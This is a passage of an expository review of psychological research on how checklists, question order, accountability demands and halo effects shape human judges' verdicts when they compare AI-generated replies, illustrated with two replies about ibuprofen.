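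Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when the diagram split it into two branches. The ibuprofen checklist has four sub-questions about presentation (wording, order, length and tone) but only one about the drug interaction. If judges respond to divided topics in the same way, presentation will count for more merely because it has more sub-questions. Combining the four into one would reduce that risk but give the developer less detailed feedback.

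Unlike the students, judges of AI outputs have some protection, because they can read the replies. If the evaluator had forgotten to ask about the drug interaction, anyone comparing the two replies would probably still notice that B leaves it out, because A mentions it. A judge who saw only B, or two replies that both left it out, would have no such reminder.

### What people forget without a list

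The fault-tree experiment compared a complete list with an incomplete one but had no group without a list, so it can't show that an incomplete list is worse than none. Whether it is worse depends on how much people think of unaided, which is less than one might hope.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. In two studies the decision was their choice of MBA programme, which they had recently made, and in the third it was a summer internship they were still choosing. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives and ticked the relevant ones. Finally, they matched the ticked items with their own lists, which showed what they had left out.

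| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives they had thought of | Relevant objectives they recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, weekend executive students | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, people missed more than half of the objectives that they later called relevant. The internship group had a week to think and a reminder halfway through, so haste doesn't explain the omissions. People missed important objectives too. Among the executive students, who ranked their top ten a week later, 35% had not thought of the objective they ranked first. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for those they had thought of.

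The master list may have suggested some of these objectives to students rather than reminded them of ones they already had. "Gives me pride from landing a prestigious internship" may sound important to a student who reads it but would never have acted on it. Bond and colleagues guarded against careless ratings by adding an objective that nobody had mentioned and that wasn't on the master list. It scored only 2.9, so students weren't rating everything highly. But they had never ticked that item, so the check doesn't rule out that seeing an objective on the list made it seem more important. Students were also generous in matching their own entries to the list, which had the opposite effect of making their unaided efforts look more complete than they were.

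People seem to explore one kind of consideration thoroughly and largely skip another. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, sorted the objectives from the earlier studies into four categories per decision. In the first study, people thought of 2.6 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.58 in the one they covered worst. An even spread would have produced 1.84 and 1.36.

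The same paper contains the most direct test of whether a partial list is worse than none. New MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a programme. Some were given only blank lines, some were given blank lines under headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs", and others were given four sample objectives "to get you started". In the usable sample of 158 people, those with only blank lines listed 9.2 objectives on average, and those with headings listed 12.7. Those with examples listed 12.2, including the four they were given. Adjusting for this reduced their average to about 10.5, which was not significantly different from the average with only blank lines.

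In Bond and colleagues' study, people who saw four sample objectives listed 8.2 others, while people given blank lines listed about 7. Research on memory had raised the concern that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, but these figures show no sign of that. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a partial list does not always narrow attention, even when it covers only a small part of the subject.

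The wording may have helped, because "to get you started" invites additions. An evaluation form with twelve boxes and a submit button does not, and judges who have filled in every box may feel that they are finished. No study described here compares the two, but the difference would explain why the examples did so little harm while the shortened car diagram led people to overlook so much.

### When a list widens attention and when it narrows it

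A simple calculation puts the two sides together. Let p be the share of the important considerations that a judge would notice without a list. With a list, the judge notices a share q of the listed considerations and a share u of the unlisted ones. If the list covers a share c of everything important, the judge now notices cq + (1 – c)u. This is more than p whenever

c > (p – u) / (q – u)

A judge who would notice half of what matters unaided, roughly the figure in the studies of objectives, might notice 95% of what is on a list but only 30% of what isn't. The list then helps this judge notice more overall if it covers more than about 31% of what matters, which even a mediocre checklist should do. A specialist might notice 85% unaided. If the specialist also notices 95% of what is on the list, but the list cuts their attention to unlisted features to 50%, it must cover about 78% of what matters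 to help. A checklist that helps non-specialists could therefore hinder doctors.

These values are illustrative, and the specialist's result depends heavily on u. If the specialist still noticed 80% of unlisted features, the list would need to cover only a third of what matters. The mechanics seemed to remember more of the missing causes than the students did, which is mildly encouraging, though they remembered far from all. Reading two replies probably brings more to mind than a blank page does, so p is likely higher for judges than for students listing their objectives.

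Evaluators can't do much about p, but they can improve c. People who write a checklist from memory face the same difficulty as the students, and may leave out half of the items they would accept as important if shown them. Several writers working separately should do better, provided they don't all miss the same category, which headings should help prevent. Bond and colleagues also found that people added worthwhile objectives when they were challenged to do better and warned that important ones were missing. An evaluator could give judges a similar warning, which might keep u from falling and would probably work better than a comments box with no prompt.

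The calculation treats all considerations alike, but a list that helps judges notice more on average can still lead them to miss the one that should decide the verdict. Judges may also notice everything on a checklist but give too much weight to a missing source or an awkward sentence because each has its own line. An incomplete list is most dangerous when the decisive feature is missing from both the checklist and the replies. If neither reply warned about the blood pressure tablets, a sub-question about drug interactions might be the only thing that made a non-specialist think of them.

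## How much work judges put into justifying the overall verdict

A judge who notices everything important about the two ibuprofen replies still has to reach an overall verdict. The twelve answers on the form don't determine whether Reply A's warning about the drug interaction outweighs Reply B's source, dose limit and better presentation.

People might use "justification" to mean any of three things. Weighing is the private thinking by which a judge decides that the warning matters more than the source. Written reasons are what the judge types into a comments box. Accountability is the judge's expectation of having to defend the verdict to somebody, even if nobody ever asks. A judge can weigh the replies carefully without writing any reasons, or write fluent reasons for a verdict reached in two seconds.

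Sub-questions could reduce all three. If the count is ten yeses against eight, a judge may accept it as the verdict without asking whether harm should count for more than tone. She can also copy her answers into the comments box as reasons. If she expects a challenge, she can point to the completed form, and she may feel that she has already made her case by answering everything the evaluator asked.

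A checklist could also have the opposite effect. It makes a judge decide on twelve points, including some she might otherwise have skipped, and lets an auditor check each decision.

### The same essays marked in different orders

The most direct evidence comes from American school essays. In summer 2005 the National Writing Project, a network for teachers of writing, had teachers score more than 7,500 pieces of pupils' work. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, used 257 of the essays, from grades 6 to 8, to compare four ways of scoring. Teachers gave an overall score on a six-point scale, scores for six traits (ideas, organization, voice, sentence fluency, word choice and conventions, meaning grammar, spelling and punctuation), or both. Two teachers scored every essay in each arrangement, and a third stepped in if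 their scores differed by more than a point.

| Arrangement | Teachers | Mean overall score | Mean composite score (average of the six traits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts-first | 6 | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| Verdict-first | 28 | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Overall question alone | 5 | 2.79 | none |
| Sub-questions alone | 8 | none | 2.81 |

The overall scores were significantly higher when the parts came first than in the other two arrangements, which hardly differed from each other. Singer and LeMahieu therefore recommend asking for the overall score first whenever an evaluator wants both overall and part scores.

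Singer and LeMahieu also had eight teachers think aloud while scoring. One parts-first teacher's transcript had two single-spaced pages about the traits, then one sentence about the overall score. Another said that adding the overall score afterwards felt natural, "like icing on the cake". The researchers had the impression that parts-first teachers reached the overall score extraordinarily fast, but didn't time anyone.

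Their explanation is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for enough information to support a credible decision rather than waiting for all of it. On this account, a teacher looks for evidence that an essay has reached a certain level and awards that level once she has found enough. A teacher who scores six traits searches six times, so she has more chances to find something to reward. Teachers who hesitated between a 3 and a 4 on a trait tended to give the pupil the benefit of the doubt. By the time they reached the overall question, they had built up a favourable case, which they based the overall score on. There is less room for this when scoring conventions, where teachers mostly look for errors, and this was the only trait on which parts-first scores weren't significantly higher.

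The last row of the table is a problem for this explanation. The teachers who scored only the traits also searched six times per essay, with no overall score to hold them back, yet their composite was 2.81, compared with 3.11 for the parts-first teachers. If repeated searching raises scores, it should have raised theirs. Unlike them, the parts-first teachers had trained on both kinds of scoring and knew that an overall question was coming. These six teachers may also simply have been more generous, which would raise the trait scores and the overall score together, as happened here. Their ordinary conventions scores are slight evidence against generosity, but a generous teacher has little leeway with spelling errors either.

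The significance tests don't help with this, because they treat the essays as the sample. They are good evidence that these six teachers would have scored other essays higher too, but not that six other teachers would have. Suppose that after training, teachers' average scores still differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The gap between a random six and a random 28 would then have a standard deviation of

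0.3 × √(1/6 + 1/28) ≈ 0.135

and the observed gap of 0.23 would be about 1.7 times that, which is nothing remarkable. If the teachers differed by only 0.15, chance would be a poor explanation. The groups that used a single method are no firmer a baseline, since they were 13 other teachers working in a different place three months later.

In Singer and LeMahieu's study, the parts-first teachers' mean overall score (3.00) was significantly below their composite (3.11), so they weren't just reporting the average of their trait scores. But they could still have been restating those scores with unequal weights. Their highest trait score was 3.38, for voice, and giving voice less weight than the other traits would have brought the overall score closer to 3.00.

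It is more useful to know how far the two scores drifted apart on individual essays. The published statistics make it possible to work this out. If d is the average gap between composite and overall score, n the number of essays and F the test statistic for the gap, the standard deviation of the gap across essays is

s = d × √n / √F

For the parts-first order, d is 0.11 and F is 50.92, so s is about 0.25 points. For the verdict-first order, s is about 0.28. Rounding in the published means makes each figure uncertain by about 0.02. If a teacher only rounded her own trait average to a whole number, s would be up to about 0.2 after her scores were averaged with a colleague's. So overall scores stayed close to the composite in both orders, and were only slightly closer when the traits came first. If teachers had stopped weighing once they had answered the sub-questions, the difference between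 the two orders would probably be bigger.

That isn't conclusive, because the verdict-first teachers may have had their own reason for keeping the scores close together. One said she expected her trait scores and overall score to be fairly consistent and had to remind herself that they needn't match. She could have been adjusting the trait scores to fit the overall score she had already given.

### Whether the effort has gone or only moved

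A defender of checklists could accept the story of the two pages and the one sentence and see nothing wrong with it. A doctor who examines a patient for half an hour and then gives the diagnosis in five words hasn't been careless. Likewise, the teacher had already found the essay's strengths and weaknesses, so she had little left to do. She probably did more work in total than a teacher who gave only an overall score, since teachers in every arrangement gave overall scores much faster than trait scores.

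This defence is right if judges weighed the parts against each other while working on them, but they may not have. Establishing that Reply B names a source doesn't help a judge decide how much a source matters, and a judge could write two pages about twelve features without comparing any of them.

The difference should show up when the sub-questions conflict. If one reply is ahead on nearly everything, a judge has little left to weigh and can answer at once. If one reply has the warning and the other has more yeses, a judge who is still weighing should take longer after the last sub-question and should sometimes choose against the count. Judges who are equally quick in both cases and always pick the reply with more yeses have probably stopped weighing. Singer and LeMahieu's study can't settle this without timings, and total time on the form wouldn't be enough, because it would mostly reflect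 the twelve sub-questions.

Some judges will weigh the replies early, perhaps by deciding at the question about harm that nothing else can make up for it. They would reach the overall verdict quickly, but their verdicts would still differ from the count. An evaluator could also ask a few judges, without warning, why the winning reply won. Someone who had weighed the replies should be able to explain why the interaction matters more than the source, while someone who hadn't might just list the answers.

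### Expecting to answer for the verdict

Decades of psychological research give less support than one might expect for restoring any lost effort by telling judges that they will have to defend their verdicts. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large literature to establish when accountability reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They also asked whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think. Similarly, if judges write longer comments after an evaluator announces an audit, the evaluator can't be sure that they are thinking differently about their verdicts.

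How much work people put into justifying a judgement depends a good deal on whether they know what their audience wants to hear. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some expected their answers to remain confidential. Others expected to justify them to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half wrote down their thoughts before giving their answers, and half did so afterwards.

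The results supported three predictions. People who knew the other person's views shifted their own towards them, which saved them the trouble of thinking the issue through. People who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a stand, thought in a more balanced way and tried to anticipate objections. People who had already taken a stand spent most of their effort defending it.

A checklist tells judges more about their audience by showing what the evaluator values. If a judge expects to justify her verdict to that evaluator, it is easy to choose whichever reply does best on the list. If she has only the overall question, she knows less about which views to conform to and has more reason to think of objections herself.

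The experiment also complicates the advice to ask for the verdict first. That order protects the verdict from the sub-questions, but any reasons the judge writes afterwards are likely to defend it. If the sub-questions come first, she has already committed herself to twelve answers and may feel that she has to stand by their total. These inferences come from an experiment on political opinions and may be wrong for judges with a checklist. But they suggest that an evaluator who wants open-minded reasons should ask for them before both the verdict and the sub-questions.

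Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US public officials, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The kind that helps, he said, is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". For it to work, people must respect the audience, be unaware of its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Evaluators who publish a detailed checklist and then audit judges against it do not provide this kind of accountability.

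Evaluators also have to decide what judges should answer for. Outcome accountability means answering for whether a judgement was right, and process accountability means answering for how the judge reached it. Without an answer key, evaluators can't check outcomes directly, so process accountability is the obvious choice. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter about managing employees, reviews experimental research that emphasises the benefits of process accountability, but also points to blind spots in that research.

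Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, compared having to justify the judgement process with having no accountability. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous pictured bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. In one experiment, with 144 people, the features combined in a complicated way, so remembering similar bugs worked better than adding up the features. In the other, with 110 people, toxicity was a weighted sum of the four features, like a composite score. Some participants had to explain 20 of their 250 training judgements, without knowing in advance which ones, well enough for another person to reproduce them.

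Writing explanations improved neither accuracy nor consistency, and didn't change how people made their estimates. In the final test, people who had written explanations were off by 6.2 points on average in both experiments, compared with 5.5 and 5.8 for people who had not. These differences are too small to show that explaining did harm. The only clear effect was that people felt a little less confident immediately after explaining a judgement. People who wrote more informative explanations weren't noticeably more accurate.

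Hoffmann and colleagues note that most earlier studies compared process accountability with outcome accountability. If answering for outcomes makes people's judgements worse, answering for the process will look good by comparison even if it has no effect. They also concede that 20 explanations may have been too few to change anyone's approach. Another reason for caution is that participants learned the correct answer after every training judgement. This feedback, which judges of AI outputs rarely get, could easily have hidden any benefit from explaining.

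*The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* (2001), an auditing study, comes nearer to the situation of a judge with a checklist. Some participants had a decision aid, a tool that recommends an answer. People without the aid performed better if they had to justify all their judgements, but the requirement made no such difference for people with it. One explanation is that people who already have an answer and a reason for it don't think harder just because they have to justify it. Another possibility is that the aid brought the same improvement by itself, leaving the requirement little to add. A checklist is a weaker influence than such an aid because it doesn't recommend a verdict, but it would become much more like an aid if the form displayed a running total.

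### When giving reasons helps

Getting judges to reason more explicitly may make their verdicts worse. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) had people think about their reasons before making a judgement, and measured the quality of their judgements objectively. Explicit reasoning led to worse judgements on an "intuitive" task and better ones on an "analytic" task. This difference between tasks explains much of the conflict between studies, and may explain Wilson and Schooler's results with jam and college courses. In the course experiment, according to *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, students who rated every piece of information did even worse than students who listed reasons.

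Most overall questions mix the two sorts of task. A judge can work out step by step whether ibuprofen is risky for someone on blood pressure tablets, and can be right or wrong about it. It is harder to reason about whether a reply would reassure a worried person, and a judge who has to defend her impression may replace it with something easier to put into words. If McMackin and Slovic's result applies here, demanding the same amount of explanation for every sub-question will probably improve some answers and make others worse, so evaluators should ask for reasons about accuracy and harm but accept an impression of tone without an explanation.

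### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Written reasons are useful evidence of weighing only if they produced the verdict. An influential view in psychology, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is that people mostly don't know why they choose as they do and make up a plausible story afterwards. If so, judges' comments would reveal little about how they reached their verdicts.

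Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that people know more than this. In three of their studies, each with about 300 Americans, participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's dialogue. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, as estimated from the choices.

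For homes, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was .80 in one study and .86 in the other. For films it was .57. About half of the participants in the housing studies had an easy task, because they had used only one attribute and just had to name it. Without them, the correlations were still .75 and .82. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, guessed the weights less accurately than the participant did. So participants weren't just inferring their weights from their choices.

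They were worse at describing how they had turned the weights into a choice, such as whether they had considered everything or used a shortcut. Those who had used a particular shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. Judges' reasons may have the same weakness. A judge could correctly report that harm mattered most to her and still not know whether she had balanced it against the other features or stopped once she had found a winner.

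Morris and colleagues' participants had an easier job than most judges, because the attributes were laid out for them and they reported their weights on the same list. A judge who writes a free comment without a checklist has to find the features as well as describe their influence. The studies also concern preferences over many choices, and a person could know her usual priorities without knowing why she chose Reply A on one occasion. The participants gave their reports after they had finished choosing, so the reports couldn't affect the choices. Wilson and colleagues found that when people think about reasons first, their attitudes often shift towards whatever those reasons imply. A judge's stated reasons might therefore be accurate only because having to state them changed the verdict.

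### Twenty words per choice

Some evaluators require written reasons. In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) tested whether AI models can judge answers to questions about very long collections of video. To check their test, they paid online workers to choose the better answer in 152 pairs, with three workers for each pair. Workers could not declare a tie and had to explain each choice in at least 20 words before submitting it. They chose the intended answer 93.0% of the time.

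The AI judges were told to analyse four criteria in turn and then work out the overall winner from those analyses. If the criteria disagreed, they had to give accuracy the most weight, so part of the weighing was already done for them. The human judges, by contrast, had to give a reason for an overall choice. The best AI judge chose the intended answer 75.4% of the time, but the gap between it and the human judges doesn't show which procedure is better, because the human judges also had help finding the relevant moments in the videos and a form that highlighted the differences between the answers. Every human judge had to write an explanation, so there is no way to tell whether the requirement improved their choices.

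A minimum length discourages people from clicking through without reading, but it can't ensure that they weigh anything. A judge of the ibuprofen replies might write "Reply B is better because it names a source, gives a dose limit, has a clear order and is more courteous," or she might write "Reply A warns that ibuprofen can interfere with blood pressure tablets, which matters more than the missing source or dose limit." Both explanations are 21 words long. She could write the first by copying four answers from the checklist, but to write the second she has to weigh the points against each other.

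## How the overall impression colours the answers to sub-questions

A judge who prefers Reply B can justify her choice by pointing to four yeses on the checklist, but she may have given some of those yeses because she already preferred B. Most people form some opinion of a text within a few lines, and her twelve answers may mostly repeat that opinion. If B looks tidy and confident, she may be lenient about its accuracy, and if A's muddled order has annoyed her, she may also mark it down for tone.

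The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920. He wrote that raters coloured their ratings of separate features with "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole" (quoted in Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012, *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*). An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be that closely related, though clever cadets may well make better leaders.

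### Halo and true correlation

Correlated ratings are rarely as suspicious as they are for intelligence and physique. Good replies tend to be good in several ways at once, so an accurate judge's answers to sub-questions will correlate too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) add a less obvious explanation in *The Halo Effect*. A football player may like hearty men and find brawny men handsome, while a drama student may like witty men and find lean men handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even though neither rating influenced the other.

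Whatever the cause, correlated answers carry less information than their number suggests. If every pair among k answers has a correlation of ρ, their average varies as much as the average of only

m = k / (1 + (k – 1)ρ)

unrelated answers. For twelve answers, m is 2.8 when ρ is .3, 1.6 when it is .6 and 1.1 when it is .9. If the features really do go together, the twelve answers are redundant but still correct. If the correlation comes from halo, some of the answers are wrong, and the no that should have stood out, such as the one about the drug interaction, may have turned into a yes.

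It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether sub-scores correlate because of a halo effect or because the qualities themselves go together. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 124 crowd workers rate 200 conversations on 18 dimensions. In each conversation, one person recommended films to another, as an AI system might. Thirteen of the dimensions fell into three tightly correlated groups, which Müller and colleagues interpret as a strong halo effect. But someone who understands what a film-goer wants will probably also make accurate and useful suggestions. The correlations were also between scores averaged over about five raters, which should remove much of any one rater's personal impression. The other five dimensions, including humanness and rapport, looked more distinct, but they were among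 those on which raters agreed least. Noise lowers correlations, so these dimensions may have looked distinct only because their ratings were noisy.

### The same lecturer, warm or cold

Nisbett and Wilson avoided this problem by changing the impression and keeping the features the same. They filmed two interviews with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a strong accent. In one he was friendly and respectful towards students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. Each of 118 American students watched one version, rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

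On an eight-point scale, the lecturer scored 5.48 for liking in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

He might have smiled more when he was playing the warm part, so another 34 students watched with the sound off. They rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. The evidence about his accent is weaker, because a silent film can't show whether he also softened his accent in the warm version.

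Most students who were asked whether liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings said it hadn't. Others were asked the reverse, and those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They seem to have reversed cause and effect. A judge who writes that Reply B is better because it is clearer may be making the same mistake. Morris and colleagues' participants knew their own priorities much better, but they were choosing between options such as homes of a stated size, which stays the same however much someone likes the home.

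Sub-questions probably differ in the same way. The students were rating how appealing something was, and a general impression can easily affect that kind of rating. It can also have some effect on answers to "Is the tone courteous?", but very little on answers to "Does it name a source?" It may affect answers about accuracy more than one would expect, because a judge who can't check a claim about blood pressure tablets has to rely mostly on how trustworthy the reply seems.

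All the students first rated how much they liked the lecturer, so the experiment can't show whether answering an overall question strengthens the effect. They would have formed an impression of the lecturer even if they hadn't been asked.

### How much halo there is in essay marks

Lai and colleagues tried to measure halo at Pearson, an education company that marks school tests. Four groups of 40 raters each scored a different trait of the same 2,000 pupils' responses, from 0 to 3. A fifth group of 40 scored all four traits. Two raters from each group read each response, and the researchers added their scores. When different people score each trait, one person's impression can't spread from trait to trait, so any extra correlation between traits in the fifth group is a sign of halo.

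| Pair of traits | Correlation, different raters for each trait | Correlation, same raters for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Organization and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organization and conventions | .52 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

All six correlations were .12 to .17 higher when the same raters scored everything. Lai and colleagues estimate that the halo effect may have inflated them by as much as 16 to 24%.

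They had not assigned raters to groups at random, and the groups differed noticeably in age, so the fifth group might have been unusual in other ways. But its own figures also point to something like halo. Two raters in that group agreed only modestly, with correlations of .43 on development and .48 on organization. Adding two raters' scores together raises the reliability to about .60 and .65. If a rater's errors on one trait had nothing to do with her errors on the other, the two traits could not correlate by more than

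√(.60 × .65) ≈ .62

They correlated at .73, so the errors must have been correlated too. Halo would have this effect, but so would leniency, because a lenient rater gives higher marks for every trait on every essay. Some of the increase in the table may therefore be due to leniency.

The first column of correlations shows that the traits correlated at .54 on average even when a different rater scored each one. By the formula above, that makes four traits equivalent to about 1.5 unrelated ones. With the same raters, the average was .67 and the four traits were equivalent to about 1.3. Most of the overlap therefore didn't come from a rater's impression spreading between scores. Lai and colleagues concluded that, even without halo, the marks supported at most two separate qualities, conventions and everything else, with an estimated correlation of .85 between them.

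That may slightly understate the halo. Someone who scores only voice still reads the whole essay, and an impression shared by several raters can raise all their scores even though each scores a different trait. Lai and colleagues did find, using a statistical model, unexplained variation shared by the separately scored traits. They thought this odd and suggested studying whether other aspects of an essay affect raters who score only one.

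Without a comparison group, researchers have to estimate halo from the correlation that remains after a model accounts for each essay's quality and each rater's severity. These estimates can depend heavily on which raters the model includes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports that the same trained human raters had halo values between .00 and .26 when the model included only humans, and between .36 and .59 when it also included AI judges. Readers can therefore learn little from a halo value alone about how far to trust a set of checklist answers.

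### Moskowitz's dilemma

When the same judge gives both an overall verdict and answers to sub-questions, a critic can object to either order, as the food researcher Howard Moskowitz pointed out in 2004. Rating a product's attributes first may bias tasters' overall liking, while rating their liking first may lead them to bend the attribute ratings to justify it. Singer and LeMahieu's advice to ask for the overall score first addresses only the objection to rating attributes first.

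*'Liking then CATA' or 'CATA then liking'?* (Geffroy, Maza and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders in four wine tastings with 81, 103, 101 and 66 people. Everyone tasted four wines, said how much they liked each one, and ticked which of nine words described it (check-all-that-apply, or CATA). About half of each panel, chosen at random, gave their liking first, and the rest ticked the words first.

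To measure how well the ticked words separated the wines, they calculated how many tasters were needed for the descriptions to typically differ by more than chance, at the 5% level. A smaller number means clearer descriptions.

| Wines | Tasters, verdict-first and parts-first | Tasters needed, verdict-first | Tasters needed, parts-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, with different amounts of erythritol | 42 and 39 | 21 | 15 |
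| Red, with different amounts of a stevia sweetener | 52 and 51 | not reached | 40 |
| Two rosé blends, each served twice | 50 and 51 | not reached | not reached |
| White, from four grape varieties | 33 and 33 | not reached | 33 |

The verdict-first groups described the wines less distinctly in three tastings, and neither group did well with the rosés, which were very similar. A halo effect could explain the difference between the groups. People may tick pleasant words for wines they like and unpleasant words for wines they dislike, and because their preferences differ, the words stop matching particular wines. Geffroy and colleagues mention Moskowitz's explanation but say they don't know the cause and didn't set out to find it. Tasters might also have paid less attention to the list after answering what seemed to be the main question, or remembered the taste less clearly by then.

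The groups were small, so the results could be due to chance. If order made no difference, three clear results would all favour the same order a quarter of the time. The tastings also weren't fully independent, because 64% of the students in the first three took part in all of them.

Evidence that answering the sub-questions first changes the overall verdict is weaker still. When people described the wines before rating how much they liked them, more of the differences in liking between wines reached significance. In the first tasting, for example, the liking scores separated the wines into three levels rather than two. Describing the wines may have sharpened people's preferences, but a difference can easily be significant in one small group and not in another by chance. When Geffroy and colleagues analysed both orders together, they found no effect of order on liking scores in any tasting.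 Earlier tests with chocolate mousse and beer had found no clear difference between the two orders either.

Ares and Jaeger (2015), in *Examination of Sensory Product Characterization Bias*, give some reason to doubt that liking distorts descriptions much. In three studies with 344 people, they compared tick-box descriptions collected with and without a liking question and found only isolated, weak signs of bias. In seven more studies, people with different preferences did use some words differently, particularly words that were vague or complex, described intensity, or already implied liking. A checklist writer could therefore replace "Is the length suitable?" with a word limit. Ares and Jaeger also suggest leaving out the liking question when the descriptions matter more.

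Judging by the food studies as a whole, asking for the overall verdict first seems to pose a modest risk to the sub-question answers. An evaluator who mainly needs the verdict can reasonably accept that risk, but one who mainly wants to tell a developer what to fix has less reason to, and might do better to ask different judges for the verdict.

### Giving each feature to a different judge

Evaluators can take this separation further by giving each judge only one feature to assess. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, compare two ways of dividing the assessment of job or university applicants among judges. In holistic allocation, each judge assesses a few applicants in full. In segmented allocation, each judge assesses one or two attributes, such as essays or grades, for many applicants.

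Segmented judges see more of the applicants, which should give them a better idea of what counts as good. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed 200 online workers the scores of either 5 or 20 applicants from a pool of 1,000 and asked them to guess which fifth of the pool each score belonged to. Those who saw 5 scores were wrong by 1.14 fifths on average, and those who saw 20 by 0.84. In the second group, the error fell from 0.95 on the first five scores to 0.74 on the last five. The workers were judging bare numbers for a single attribute, so the experiment is evidence for seeing more cases, not for splitting up features as such. Seeing more cases also matters more for a five-point scale than for a yes/no question about whether a reply names a source.

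Splitting the work between judges makes it less efficient. A judge who sees the whole file can stop reading after one very poor mark, while judges who each assess one part in parallel have to finish their share. In simulations with 200 applicants and two attributes, judges who assessed the second attribute only for applicants who did well on the first still usually found the best applicant if the attributes were strongly correlated. The shortcut is riskier when the attributes are weakly correlated, because a judge who stops early might miss an applicant's main strength.

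The results on bias are mixed, and come from a theorem and simulations rather than from human judges. Suppose half of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group, each applicant has two equally good attributes, and one of two judges gives disadvantaged applicants zero for everything. Under holistic allocation, the best applicant is disadvantaged half of the time and then has an even chance of getting the biased judge, so the wrong person wins a quarter of the time. Under segmented allocation, every disadvantaged applicant loses half of their score, so the best of them wins only if they are more than twice as good as the best rival. If p is the probability that the best applicant is disadvantaged and clears that bar, the wrong person wins with probability ½ – p. Segmented allocation helps only if p is above a quarter. If the judge is biased about only one of the two attributes, segmented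 allocation never does worse than holistic allocation.

None of this tests whether splitting reduces halo. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges will be less biased if they can't see irrelevant information about an applicant, but leave that for future research. Ito and Kashima (2024) come closer in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, where crowd workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 job profiles for coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality, either in separate tasks or all at once. When workers rated everything at once, the variance between one worker's scores for the same text was 37% lower for reviews and 28% lower for profiles.

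Halo would bring the scores together like this, but some of the drop probably has other causes. The separate tasks ran on different days, so changes in a worker's mood would have made those scores differ more. The combined task always came last, and many workers did both kinds of task. Scores also varied less from one text to another in the combined task, which suggests that workers were avoiding extreme ratings in general. Still, the result agrees with Lai and colleagues'. Sunkavalli also roughly halved the halo in AI judges' scores by asking about each feature separately.

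Splitting sub-questions among judges works best when the material can also be divided. A university can send an applicant's grades to one person and the essay to another, but the ibuprofen reply has no separate parts for accuracy, tone and clarity. A judge asked only about tone would still have to read the whole reply, and would form an impression of all of it.

When the material can be divided among judges, the division protects their answers from the overall impression, but it also means that no judge has seen the whole. The person who read the essay doesn't know the grades, so she can't say whether a brilliant essay makes up for poor ones. Showing her the rest of the file would let her give an overall verdict, but it would also give her the general impression that the division was meant to prevent. The evaluator could bring in another judge to read everything and answer only the overall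 question. Otherwise the evaluator has only a set of separate scores, and Wang and colleagues average theirs.

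## When a formula takes over from the judge

Researchers have repeatedly found that simple formulas predict outcomes better than experts who have the same information, ever since the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the question in 1954. An evaluator could therefore argue that judges should answer only the sub-questions, and that the overall verdict should be an average of their scores.

### What averaging removes

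Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose a judge scores a reply on k features, and each score misses the true value by an error with variance s². If any two errors have a correlation of r, the error in the average score has a variance of

s² × (1 + (k – 1)r) / k

With ten scores and an s² of 1, the variance of the average is 0.10 when the errors are unrelated and 0.46 when r is .4. In the second case, doubling the number of questions to twenty would only lower the variance to 0.43, and no number of questions could bring it below 0.40. The halo effect produces correlated errors, so it damages a composite score more than ordinary carelessness does.

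Averaging also brings the replies closer together, so a smaller error isn't a gain in itself. If the true qualities have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the ratio of real variation to error by

(1 + (k – 1)ρ) / (1 + (k – 1)r)

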